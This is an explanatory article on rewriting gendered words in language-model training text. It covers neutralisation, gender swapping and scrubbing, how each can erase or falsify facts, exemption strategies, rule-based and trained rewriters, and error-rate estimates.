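# Neutralising gendered words in AI training text: lost facts, new errors, shifted bias and how to check for them

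## What neutralising training text means and why it is done

Neutralising training text means replacing words that indicate a person's gender with words that do not, in the documents used to train a language model. For example, "she" becomes "they", and "fireman" becomes "firefighter". Researchers hope that a model trained on text that seldom contains "fireman" will be less likely to treat a firefighter as male by default. *From Showgirls to Performers* (Bartl and Leavy, 2024) traces the idea to feminist linguists, who have argued for the same changes in human writing since the 1970s.

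### How word counts become stereotypes

The language models behind chatbots assign a probability to every word that might come next in a text. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. This procedure does not distinguish facts about the world from writers' habits. If "he" follows "the engineer said that" more often than "she" does in the training text, training leads the model to give "he" a higher probability.

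Qian, Ross and colleagues note in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) that the training text of PaLM, a large Google model from the same year, had about five and a half times as many "he/him" references as "she/her" ones. A model that only reproduced this ratio would produce "he" rather than "she" about 85 per cent of the time (5.5 out of 6.5) when the context gave no other hint. It would usually refer to an engineer as "he" simply because "he" was more common in the training text as a whole.

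More specific stereotypes come from how often gendered words appear near particular words. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, examined Dolma, the public text collection used to train the model OLMo 7B. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female terms in the sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female, with "homemaker" the furthest at 84.8 per cent. They then had the model write about the same occupations. The average split between the genders was roughly 75 to 25 in the documents and 85 to 15 in the model's output, so the model exaggerated the imbalance in its training text. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, similarly found that as a system's prediction error fell during training, its measured gender bias grew.

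The number of gendered words in training text is only one of several causes of a model's gender bias, so editing those words addresses only part of the problem. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pre-training) and then on smaller sets (fine-tuning and related methods), and the later stages can shift the bias in the opposite direction. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to write about workers in 15 occupations without specifying their gender. Every later stage raised the odds of a female character, and after the last stage the odds were 3.14 times those for the pre-trained model. Yet the fine-tuning text contained only 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, which the researchers consider too few to explain the change, and it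 mentioned most of the 15 occupations mainly in connection with men. The ranking of occupations from more to less "male" persisted through all the stages.

### Three ways to change a sentence

Researchers use the label "gender rewriting" for rather different operations. The definition in *GeNRe* (2025), a paper on rewriting French, covers sentences that neutralise gender, sentences that adopt inclusive forms and sentences that switch to another gender. The differences show up as soon as one applies the methods to the same (invented) sentence:

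| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Nancy, a waitress, said she would call her mother. |
| Neutralisation | Nancy, a server, said they would call their mother. |
| Gender swapping | Nancy, a waiter, said he would call his father. |
| Scrubbing | , a waitress, said would call mother. |

Neutralisation replaces gendered words with gender-neutral ones. How many words it replaces depends on the word list used by the rewriter, the program that makes the changes. A longer list would also turn "mother" into "parent".

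Gender swapping replaces a gendered word with its opposite. Most papers call it counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA, and in the original definition by Lu and colleagues it adds text without removing any. Given a training set *D* of texts *x* with correct answers *y*, and a swapping operation *c*, the new training set is

*D* ∪ {(*c*(*x*), *y*) : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *D*}.

Gender swapping can keep every original and add a copy with the genders reversed and the same correct answer. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a Python package for such methods, calls this the two-sided version; the one-sided version discards the original. Two-sided swapping of a text with PaLM's ratio would produce equal numbers of "he" and "she". One-sided swapping of every sentence would reverse the ratio, so it makes sense only for part of a text or with some random choice of target.

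As an exception, Lu and colleagues' program leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to the same person as a proper name. Otherwise, it would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Applying this exception requires coreference information, which links pronouns to the people or things they refer to. In the sentence about Nancy, their rule would change only "mother".

Scrubbing deletes gender markers without replacing them. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) removed the subject's first name from online biographies, along with eleven words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". "Waitress" and "mother" are not among them, so both remain in the table. The broken grammar is tolerable for a program that sorts biographies by occupation, as theirs did, but would be much less so for a model meant to learn English from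 the text.

The three methods also differ in whether they keep the text true. The neutralised sentence is still true of Nancy, but a reader learns less from it. The swapped sentence is false of her, although two-sided swapping keeps the true version as well. A good or bad result for swapping is therefore only weak evidence about neutralising.

### Factual and stereotypical gender

Whether the missing information matters depends on the kind of gender it conveyed. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, as with "woman" and "she", from stereotypical gender, which people attach to a word by social convention, as with "nurse" and "she" or "pilot" and "he". It notes that stereotypical gender varies with time and culture. In a wider sense, factual gender also includes any gender the text states. The word "server" doesn't indicate Nancy's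 gender, but the "she" in the original sentence shows that she is a woman.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025), which is about editing models rather than text, illustrates the goal with two prompts. A fair model should not favour one pronoun because of a stereotype after "The salesperson laughed because", but it should predict "he" after "The king laughed because". The paper adds that a model without information about factual gender could not identify the first woman to win a Nobel Prize.

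First names fit neither category well. Veloso and Schütze treat them as factual but concede that this can be inaccurate. Qian and colleagues regard a name as a proxy, a detail that reveals gender without stating it, but their program changes names anyway because earlier work found that this helped.

### The stages of a pipeline

A neutralising project involves choosing the words to change, finding them in the text, rewriting them, filtering the result, training a model on it and testing the model. *From Showgirls to Performers* reports a small-scale project that went through all of these stages.

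To choose their words, Bartl and Leavy searched a sample of 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text for nouns with endings such as "-man" and "-girl" or beginnings such as "man-". A first check by hand removed false hits such as "ramen" and left 663 nouns. A dictionary check cut these to 417, and another check by hand cut them to about 355. They then wrote a neutral partner for each word themselves, such as "crew member" for "crewman", "assassin" for "hitman" and plain "crush" for "man-crush". With plurals, the list had 692 pairs, compared with 91 in the list of an earlier program, the NeuTral Rewriter.

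Neutralising a text involves deciding which gendered words to leave unchanged. Bartl and Leavy skipped any that formed part of a name. They first replaced the other gendered nouns, then used the NeuTral Rewriter to change "he" and "she" to singular "they". For example, "He told newsmen at the scene" became "They told reporters at the scene".

Filtering decides which of the rewritten text reaches the model. Here it served mainly to save computing time rather than to catch garbled sentences. It reduced 250 million tokens to 514,000, in the end by keeping only lines in which a word had been replaced. Training can then mean building a model from nothing or, as here, fine-tuning existing ones. The tests at the end usually compare measures of bias before and after. Researchers decide whether to also test if the model still gets facts about real men and women right.

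### The supporters' case

Bartl and Leavy, in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, set out three aims for gender-inclusive language.

One aim is to end the use of masculine words for people in general, so that "mankind" becomes "humankind" and "to man" becomes "to staff". This is the easiest aim to accept on grounds of accuracy, because where "mankind" meant everybody, "humankind" loses no meaning and is arguably more exact.

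They also want to drop gender where it is irrelevant. A headmaster and a headmistress do the same job, so "headteacher" can replace both words. Phrases like "male nurse" also mark gender needlessly, and by presenting the person as an exception they reinforce the assumption that nurses are women. In support, Bartl and Leavy show that male forms dominate in a sample of ordinary text, with 44,004 uses of "spokesman" against 14,044 of "spokeswoman", and 3,830 of "businessman" against 231 of "businesswoman". But the counts don't show how many of the 3,830 were careless generics and how many described a particular man, which affects how much information is lost by neutralising them.

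The remaining aim is to include people who are neither men nor women, by using singular "they" or newer pronouns such as "xe". A model trained on text that contains only "he" and "she" will tend to sort everyone into one or the other, and so misdescribe some of its users. It is less clear that changing every pronoun to "they" helps. Qian and colleagues point out that "gender-neutral" and "non-binary" are not synonyms. If a text calls everybody "they", non-binary people are no easier to recognise than before.

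All three aims rest on the assumption, which Bartl and Leavy state openly, that sexist language in training data is one source of bias in models. Given how models predict text, this is plausible. The aims concern generic and irrelevant gender, but a rewriter that changes every "he" also changes those that refer to a particular man. Bartl and Leavy suggest that later projects might rewrite only generic pronouns.

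### What could go wrong

Neutralising can lose information. Removing gender that was true and relevant, and not only a stereotype, is overcorrection. The best-known warning comes from gender swapping, where a program built by Qian and colleagues turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor, who never existed. They accept such inventions for research on fairness but advise against the method for tasks that depend on real-world facts, such as detecting misinformation. Errors from neutralising are harder to notice. "Monarch Victoria" would be true, but a model could be trained on it many times without learning that she was a queen.

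Rewriting can also introduce errors. If "he told reporters at the scene" becomes "they told reporters at the scene", the sentence is still good English, but the reader can no longer tell whether one man or several people spoke.

Finally, the bias may shift. One measured bias may fall while another rises, or the same bias may persist in a form that is harder to see. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that scrubbing narrowed the gap in how reliably their classifier recognised men's and women's occupations, but a significant gap remained. They compare scrubbing to the curtain at a blind orchestra audition, which hides the player but not the sound of their shoes.

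### How widely developers do it

FairBERTa is probably the largest public example. Qian and colleagues trained this model from scratch on a rewritten version of a 160-gigabyte text collection. It is not a clean test of neutralising because their program also changed references to race and age, and its options for gender were "man", "woman" and a combined category for non-binary or unspecified.

Projects that only neutralise are far smaller. Bartl and Leavy rewrote about 250 million tokens for *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI* and trained a simple word-representation model on them. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.3 to write neutral versions of gendered sentences, for a total of 4,176 sentences including the originals.

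Recent documentation of very large training sets shows no sign of neutralising. NVIDIA (2026) describes a model that it released in August and pre-trained on more than 20 trillion tokens. It reports that references to "male" outnumber those to "female" in two of its document collections, and recommends that users consider counterfactual data augmentation, but does not report having applied any itself. The entry on methods used against data bias in the form accompanying NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* lists synthetic text and hand-picked prompts, but not rewriting gendered words.

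The volume of training text is hardly an obstacle to neutralising it. One NVIDIA collection of web text includes 1.9 trillion tokens of machine-written material, some of it rephrased from existing pages, though NVIDIA says it rephrases text to reduce noise and obtain fresh text. Other developers may neutralise their data without disclosing it, but the public evidence on neutralising comes from research-scale projects. Bartl and Leavy rewrote 250 million tokens, about one eighty-thousandth of what NVIDIA used for a single model.

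## Deciding which gendered words carry facts

Anyone who builds a rewriter has to choose which gendered words it will change. Many of these words can express a stereotype in one sentence and state a fact in another, so the effect of neutralising them depends on how they are used. "Chairman" may mean whoever chairs the meeting, or one particular man. "Woman" adds little to "woman doctor", but "women" is essential to the meaning of "women could not vote".

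### Four outcomes

Neutralising a gendered word can have four outcomes. The sentence may lose nothing relevant, lose information that readers can still recover from the rest of the document, lose information that they can't recover from it, or become false. The table shows the most likely outcome for each kind of use, with invented examples.

| Kind of use | Original | Neutralised | Likeliest outcome |
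|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine generic | The discovery benefited mankind. | The discovery benefited humankind. | Nothing relevant lost |
| Job title with needless gender marking | A male nurse took the call. | A nurse took the call. | Nothing relevant lost |
| Pronoun for a named person | Maria Lopez said she would appeal. | Maria Lopez said they would appeal. | Lost but recoverable |
| Kinship word | Alex's mother is a judge. | Alex's parent is a judge. | Lost for good |
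| Sex-specific biology | Only female mosquitoes bite. | Only mosquitoes bite. | Made false |
| History and law | Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. | Swiss people could not vote in national elections until 1971. | Made false |
| Group statistic | Of the 40 members, 12 are women. | Of the 40 members, 12 are people. | Made false |
| Quotation or title | Louisa May Alcott wrote *Little Women*. | Louisa May Alcott wrote *Little People*. | Made false |

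One can test whether gender is recoverable by covering the gendered word and checking if the remaining text still reveals it. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DIFAIR*, used roughly this test to build a set of sentences for measuring bias. Even with training and written guidelines, their two annotators agreed on only 86.6 per cent of the 3,293 sentences they labelled from Wikipedia and Reddit.

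Zakizadeh and colleagues kept 2,506 sentences after discarding the disputed and irrelevant ones. In 1,522 of them, about six in ten, only the covered word revealed the gender. The proportion would probably be lower for whole documents, since the annotators often worked with only part of a sentence.

### What each kind of use loses

Masculine generics, such as "man" used to mean "person", are the safest words to neutralise, but in older texts it is hard to tell whether a word is generic. If a history book says that a constitution gave "every man" the vote, the phrase usually means only men, though it can look generic. Changing it to "every person" would then wrongly imply that women could vote too.

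Job titles are nearly as safe to replace. "Spokesperson" describes the job as well as "spokesman" does, and if the text goes on to call the person "he", the reader still learns the gender. But judging each replacement separately underestimates the loss, because replacements interact. Replacing "waitress" with "server" loses little while "she" remains in the text, but once the program changes "she" as well, a first name may be the only evidence of gender left.

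Whether changing a named person's pronoun to "they" hides their gender depends on the name. Readers can still infer it from "Maria", but not from "Leslie". Some projects remove names too. The prompt in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* instructs a model to replace "every pronoun, noun, or name" for a man or a woman while keeping the meaning of the sentence. It makes no exception for real people. Replacing an invented character's name may preserve the meaning, but replacing a head of state's name changes it.

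A neutral pronoun can also be wrong. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProText* that calling someone "they" may count as misgendering if the person has stated a preference for "he" or "she". An example is a profile of a transgender woman who has said she prefers "she".

The experiment by Kotek and colleagues also gives a reason to care about permanently losing information about gender. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts in a journalistic or humorous style, without asking for neutral language. Where a text used "they" or no pronoun, the models often supplied a gender based on stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For occupations without a clear stereotype, they chose "he" more often than "she". If later models behave similarly, removing a female surgeon's gender from a text will remove the evidence against the stereotypical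 guess that she is a man.

English has everyday neutral words for some relatives, such as "parent" and "sibling", but not for an aunt or a nephew. A program must either leave such words alone or use something like "relative", which also hides how closely the people are related. In a family history, "mother" may be the only word that distinguishes the maternal line from the paternal one.

In sentences about sex-specific biology, the gendered word often carries the main fact. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, object to methods that treat social groups as interchangeable, because a model may then rate "mom" and "dad" as equally likely to give birth. They studied changes to models, not neutralised text, but the objection applies to both, since changing "a mother gives birth" to "a parent gives birth" leaves a true sentence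 that omits which parent. Neutralising much medical text would lose information in the same way.

History, law and statistics contain many statements about women or men as a group. Neutralising these statements usually makes them false or meaningless rather than just vaguer. For example, a sentence comparing women's wages with men's becomes a meaningless comparison of people's wages with people's.

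Quotations and titles record what somebody wrote or said, so any change makes the record inaccurate, even if the new wording is better. A thorough rewriter would turn the title of Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues' well-known paper on gender bias, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), into "Person is to Computer Programmer as Person is to Homemaker?". Quotation marks make many of these cases easy to find. In one of Kotek and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" in the text about a Mrs Thompson but left it unchanged inside a quotation about her.

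### Marie Curie, neutralised

A short biography can contain several of these uses at once. The following one is constructed for illustration, though its facts are real:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, the daughter of two teachers. She moved to Paris in 1891 and married the physicist Pierre Curie. In 1903 she became the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. After her husband died, she took over his teaching post. Their daughter Irène won a Nobel Prize in 1935.

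A rewriter that changes every gendered word except names would produce this:

> Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, the child of two teachers. They moved to Paris in 1891 and married the physicist Pierre Curie. In 1903 they became the first person to win a Nobel Prize. After their spouse died, they took over their teaching post. Their child Irène won a Nobel Prize in 1935.

Most of the changes do little harm, because "Marie" suggests that the child of two teachers was a girl and "Pierre" suggests that the spouse was a man. If a rewriter also removed first names, Curie's gender could not be recovered from the text.

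Some sentences have become ambiguous. "They moved to Paris" now seems to include Curie's parents, the two teachers, who did not move with her. The original "his" made it clear that the teaching post was Pierre's, but readers of "they took over their teaching post" have to work that out. The "their" in "their daughter" originally meant both parents, but it could now mean Marie alone.

The sentence about 1903 is false, because the first Nobel Prizes were awarded in 1901, when Wilhelm Röntgen won the physics prize. A model trained on the neutralised biography would learn an error about the history of science and miss a fact about women in it.

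Every woman is a person, so "a woman won the prize" implies "a person won the prize", and neutralising it leaves a true sentence. But "no woman had won before 1903" does not imply "no person had won before 1903", because a man might have. "First woman" means both that a woman won and that no woman had won before her, so neutralising it can make a true sentence false. "Only", "every", "most" and exact numbers carry the same risk for similar reasons.

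Gender swapping would make Curie the first man to win a Nobel Prize, in 1903, which is equally false. Scrubbing with the eleven-word list that De-Arteaga and colleagues used would keep the claim intact, because it would delete "she" but leave "woman".

Keeping the word "woman" would fix most of the problems in the neutralised version too. The claim about the prize would be true again, and the reader would know Curie's gender whatever the pronouns were. A rewriter can therefore preserve the facts by keeping only the gendered words that carry them, and researchers have proposed several ways to find those words.

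### Lists of exempt words

One approach is to list the words that a program must not change. Bolukbasi and colleagues compiled an influential list for a related task, editing word embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. They wanted to remove gender from the numbers for words like "nurse" while keeping it for words like "queen".

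They began with 26,377 common words and phrases and picked out those whose dictionary definitions contained terms such as "female", "man" or "daughter". They then checked these by hand, treating a word as neutral when in doubt, and kept 218. To cover a vocabulary of three million, they trained a classifier on this list, which brought the total to 6,449 gender-specific words. On the hand-labelled words, the classifier had an F-score of 0.627 out of 1. This measure combines the share of the words it picked that were gender-specific with the share of all gender-specific words that it found. The extended list therefore contains many mistakes.

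Bolukbasi and colleagues call the choice of words for the hand-made list subjective. The list includes "beard" and "estrogen", which they give as examples of words with exceptions, since some women have beards and men have small amounts of estrogen. They also mention words with several meanings. "Nursing" is gendered when it means breastfeeding but not when it means the profession, and to "grandfather" a regulation has nothing to do with grandfathers.

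Programs that swap genders have the same problem. When Tokpo and Calders (2023) applied a widely used word list to real biographies in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". A neutraliser working from a similar list could make a comparable mistake unless it identifies which sense of "bachelor" the writer meant.

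The bigger problem for neutralising is that the 218 exempt words include "he", "she", "chairman", "spokesman", "salesman" and "actress", which are the words a text neutraliser targets. Keeping them on the list would leave the program with little to change, but removing them would leave "she" unprotected in a sentence about Curie. Limisiewicz and colleagues, whose method edits models, likewise count "chairman" and "chairwoman" among their examples of factual gender. No list of words can separate factual uses from generic ones, because "chairman" may state a fact about a man in one document and be a careless generic in another.

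Lists also go out of date. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) criticises an earlier list for pairing "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word although it has become neutral.

Exempting a word also does not guarantee that its gender information will survive the rest of the process. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method used a list of gender-specific words to preserve relationships such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the method on 506 family analogies of this kind, which should hold in any unbiased system. With embeddings trained on news text, the error rate rose from 9.3 per cent to 27.1 per cent for the best version of the method. This test measured embeddings rather than rewritten text, and a text rewriter that exempts "niece" does at least keep the word in the text.

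### Leaving named people alone

Another approach is to exempt words that refer to a named person, as Lu and colleagues do. Applied to neutralising, their rule would keep every "she" in Curie's biography, as well as "her husband", which refers to Pierre.

The program might still miss the most important gendered word. Schemes for marking coreference differ on whether a description after "became" counts as another mention of the same person. If it doesn't, the program wouldn't link "the first woman to win a Nobel Prize" to Marie Curie, so it would preserve all the harmless pronouns but change "woman" to "person".

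The rule doesn't cover people without names, such as "my grandmother", or groups, such as Swiss women before 1971. It also needs reliable coreference information. For their coreference experiments, Lu and colleagues used the labels that came with their dataset of 2,408 documents. No such labels exist for trillions of words of web text, so a coreference program would have to supply them. They also found that two leading coreference programs of the time were biased, linking pronouns to occupations in line with gender stereotypes. Such a program may be least reliable for a woman in a "male" job, whose gender most needs protecting.

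Protecting names also preserves some bias. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a text about a man called Tom that describes him as "a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the rule leaves the pronoun unchanged, and the association between men and executives stays in the data. Two-sided swapping, which duplicates every text, even strengthens the association. Neutralising with the same exemption would leave it unchanged.

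Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on about 37,000 sentences and measured how differently it rated occupations after "he" and "she". Swapping every gendered word cut this bias by 85 per cent, while a version with the exemption for names and some grammatical corrections cut it by 46 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours indiscriminate swapping, because the test sentences contained no names and the researchers generated them in pairs with the same simple swap. Still, a large difference between the two methods is plausible, since much writing about men and women concerns named individuals.

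Hall Maudslay and colleagues responded to the problem by changing the names as well. They used United States birth records to pair 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones of similar frequency, then swapped them along with the other gendered words. In tests of stereotypical associations, such as men with careers and women with families, the average effect size was 0.95, compared with 1.39 for the best swapping method that left names alone. But swapping names turns a text about a real Elizabeth into a fluent text about a man who never existed. Neither paper offers a way to preserve as many facts as Lu and colleagues' rule while removing as much bias as Hall Maudslay and colleagues' method.

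### Matching names to known people

Entity linking is a possible compromise. A program matches each name in a text to an entry in a database of known people, such as "Marie Curie" to the physicist's record. The rewriter could then keep the gender of real people and still neutralise fictional characters, such as a Tom in a novel or textbook exercise. Qian and colleagues suggest such a pipeline for tasks that depend on facts, but did not build one.

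The most obvious gap in entity linking is that most people have no database entry. It would protect the gendered words in an encyclopedia article on Curie but not those in a local newspaper's report on a head teacher, though the report is just as factual. The program can also pick the wrong person when several share a name. Like the exemption for proper names, it doesn't protect gendered words in statements about groups.

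The databases are biased too. Hall Maudslay and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors are less likely to consider a woman notable than a man of equal stature. If a project relied on Wikipedia to decide whose gender to preserve, it would preserve the facts about men more often. The women it missed would tend to be less famous, so other documents would be less likely to supply the missing facts.

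### Is invented history acceptable in training text?

Qian and colleagues trained their rewriter on PANDA, a collection of 98,583 passages that paid workers had rewritten to change a person's gender, race or age. They acknowledge that "not all factual content will be preserved", and give as an example the passage in which Queen Victoria becomes King Victor.

In the original passage, social convention requires Victoria, as an unmarried young woman, to live with her mother even though she is queen. In the new version, convention requires the same of Victor as an unmarried young man, so the rewriting also misstates how society treated women. Neutralising the passage would be less misleading, but it would still obscure this point by describing a convention about unmarried young people.

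Such changes are common in PANDA. Four experts examined a sample of 300 passages, with two experts for each, and at least one of the two reported a change of fact in 44.7 per cent of the passages. The workers were following instructions, so this figure does not measure careless mistakes. It also includes changes of race and age.

In another dataset, the trained rewriter turned a headline about the Senate confirming Janet Yellen as head of the Federal Reserve into one about "John Yellen". This is arguably worse than "King Victor", which is at least a different name, because "John Yellen" keeps a real woman's surname and office but gives her the wrong gender.

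Qian and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that researchers have no strict obligation to reproduce the world in exact detail, and could equally describe a past in which the first human on the moon was non-binary. This defence seems sound for an experiment, because they were testing whether altered text can make language models fairer.

They advise against using the method for tasks that depend on facts, such as misinformation detection. They also warn that it weakens every association with gender, race or age, whether harmful or not. For example, it weakens the link between "queen" and "she" as well as the link between "nurse" and "she". They accepted this because deciding which associations are harmful is often subjective, but they would like to see more selective methods.

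The defence works less well for general-purpose models. A developer training a program to sort film reviews knows that it will never need to name a British monarch, but a developer pre-training a general model cannot rule out any factual question. The model's later uses may well include misinformation detection. If the method is unsuitable for such tasks, it probably does not suit a model that has to support them.

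Qian and colleagues pre-trained FairBERTa on altered general text and found no loss of performance. Its average score on six language tasks was 84.65, compared with 84.29 for a model trained on the original text. These scores do not measure whether FairBERTa lost facts. In the tasks, a model is given sentences and judges, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another, so it could do well on all six without having learned that Victoria was a queen.

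Models can probably still learn the gender of famous people from text altered in this way. Ordinary training text already contains novels, jokes and errors, and models learn many facts in spite of them. The program that produced FairBERTa's training text also selected only one word at random from each 256-token passage, identified the person or group it referred to, and changed only the references to that person or group. In many passages about Victoria it would have picked somebody else, so she would have remained a queen in much of the text. But if the program changes the gender of a scientist whose only biography is a single web page, the model has no other page from which to learn it.

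## Rewriting the text, and the errors each method makes

Once a developer has chosen which gendered words to change, the program that changes them throughout the text needs more than a list of replacements. When "she knows" becomes "they know", the verb changes too. "Her" becomes "their" in "this is her pen" but "them" in "this pen belongs to her". "He's" becomes "they're" or "they've", depending on whether it means "he is" or "he has". Researchers have handled these problems with hand-written rules, with models trained to rewrite sentences and, most recently, by prompting general-purpose language models.

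### Hand-written rules

*They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule-based rewriter for English. The rewriter first searches for words that always have the same replacement. It changes "he" and "she" to "they", and it replaces nouns from a list of eleven, such as "fireman" with "firefighter" and "mankind" with "humanity".

A dependency parser then identifies the subject of each verb, and the program makes a verb plural only if its subject was "he" or "she". In "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up", "grows" becomes "grow" because its subject is "he", but "is" stays the same because its subject is "dream".

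That leaves the words with several possible replacements, such as "her". The program writes out each version of the sentence and scores it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The score is the perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts the sentence. For a sentence of *n* tokens *w*₁ to *wₙ*, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁)).

The program keeps the version with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, which should be "this pen belongs to them" rather than "this pen belongs to their".

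Each of these components can fail. The published word list maps "policewoman" to the plural "police officers", so "a policewoman arrived" would become "a police officers arrived". It correctly maps "policeman" to "police officer", so this mistake affects only women. The parser misread "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", and the program produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark". GPT-2 sometimes ranked the wrong pronoun higher, especially for "her".

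The program made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones, partly because "her" is ambiguous. "Him" always becomes "them" and "his" usually becomes "their", but "her" could need either, and both are common. A project that used these rules would therefore add errors to text about women more often than to text about men.

The rule-based version of the NeuTral Rewriter, which Bartl and Leavy used, uses grammatical analysis to choose between "their" and "them", then runs an ordinary grammar checker to correct the verbs (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021, *NeuTral Rewriter*). The checker introduced its own errors, turning "He's worked" into "They are worked" and making changes unrelated to gender, such as "cause" to "because".

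Vanmassenhove and colleagues checked the results by hand and found 21 errors in 3,167 sentences that researchers had constructed to test for bias, but 43 errors in 500 sentences from Reddit. Errors were about thirteen times as frequent in the Reddit sentences, probably because their spelling and grammar are much less regular. Web text for pre-training is more like Reddit than like constructed test sentences, so tests on clean sentences make a rewriter look more reliable than it will be in use.

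### Word error rate

The usual measure of a rewriter's accuracy is word error rate (WER), which compares its output with a reference version written by a person:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

*S* is the number of words that differ from the reference, *D* the number missing, *I* the number added and *N* the number of words in the reference. The correct version of the sentence about singing, "They sing in the shower and dance in the dark", has ten words. The program got one wrong ("dances"), so its WER is 10 per cent. Leaving the original unchanged would give three wrong words ("she", "sings" and "dances"), or 30 per cent.

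Sun and colleagues tested their rules on 500 sentences from Twitter, Reddit, news articles, film quotes and jokes, half with masculine pronouns and half with feminine ones. The rules had a word error rate (WER) of 0.63 per cent, and a model trained on the rules' output had a WER of 0.99 per cent. A program that changed nothing would have a WER of just 12.40 per cent, because about seven words in eight should stay as they are. It is therefore more informative to compare each error with the amount of change needed. The rules' error was about 5 per cent of that amount (0.63 out of 12.40), and the model's was about 8 per cent (0.99 out of 12.40).

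WER also depends heavily on the reference version. The trained version of the NeuTral Rewriter scored 0.02 per cent on Reddit sentences in its developers' own test. Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text*, retested it after correcting the references and limiting them to gender changes, and it scored 0.75 per cent. They explain that the rewriter also corrects other grammar, which counted as right under the original references. Both scores are legitimate, but the stricter one seems more relevant to training text, since a developer who wants to neutralise gender hasn't asked for other edits.

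### How many errors in a large text?

A rough calculation shows what such an error rate means at scale. Suppose that the 250 million tokens that Bartl and Leavy rewrote are all words, that 15 per cent of them are in gendered sentences and that the rewriter gets 0.63 per cent of the words in those sentences wrong:

250,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.0063 ≈ 236,000 wrong words.

At the trained model's rate of 0.99 per cent, the result would be about 371,000. This is an illustration, not an estimate of the errors in Bartl and Leavy's text, because they used the NeuTral Rewriter's rules rather than Sun and colleagues'.

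The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The figure of 15 per cent comes from Wikipedia, where Sun and colleagues found 15 million gendered sentences among 100 million. Only a fifth of Bartl and Leavy's text is from Wikipedia. The rest is web pages and news, where the proportion may differ.
- Sun and colleagues counted only sentences with masculine pronouns or feminine ones, and left out those with both. The true share of sentences that a rewriter would change is therefore higher.
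- Gendered sentences are as long as other sentences on average, and each token is a word. In fact, some tokens are only pieces of words or punctuation marks, which makes the result too high.
- The error rate on ordinary text equals the rate on 500 test sentences, each about a single person. The real rate is probably higher.
- The rewriter makes no mistakes in sentences without gendered words. This is plausible for rules. In the retest by Amrhein and colleagues, Sun and colleagues' system made no errors in 500 such sentences.

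On these assumptions, about one word in every 1,060 would be wrong. The rewriter would have needed to change about 4.65 million words, so most of its changes would be right. Many of the errors would probably do little harm, because a model trained on thousands of examples of "they dance" is unlikely to learn "they dances" from an occasional error. Systematic errors are more worrying, because if a rewriter turns every "policewoman" into "police officers", the text contains no correct examples for a model to learn from.

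The same error rate would mean about 19 billion wrong words in the 20 trillion tokens that NVIDIA used for one model, too many for anyone to find by reading.

### Trained rewriters

A trained rewriter learns from pairs of sentences, one gendered and one neutral, much as a translation program learns from pairs in two languages. Few such pairs exist, so Sun and colleagues made their own by running their rules on the 15 million gendered sentences from Wikipedia. They included sentences that needed no change, to teach the model to leave those alone. Because about 70 per cent of the gendered sentences were masculine, they also added copies with the genders swapped to make up for the shortage of feminine examples. Even so, the trained model, like the rules, made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones.

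The model avoided some of the mistakes in its training pairs. It correctly wrote "dance" in the sentence that the parser had got wrong, and it made fewer errors with pronouns and verbs than the rules did. Its overall score was worse because nearly half of its mistakes involved spaces, emojis and unusual symbols. A trained rewriter can damage any part of a sentence because it writes the whole sentence out again, whereas rules change only the text they match.

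Vanmassenhove and colleagues got better results with the same approach. They trained a model on about 2.26 million Reddit sentences that their rules had rewritten. The model made 14 errors on the three test sets, compared with 88 for the rules, and none on the constructed sentences.

But this advantage disappeared when Bartl and Leavy applied the trained version to their collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. It often turned email addresses, digits and rare words into unintelligible text, so they went back to the rules, even though these had performed worse in the published tests. This is a serious weakness for training data, because rare words include the names of people and places that a model has few chances to learn about.

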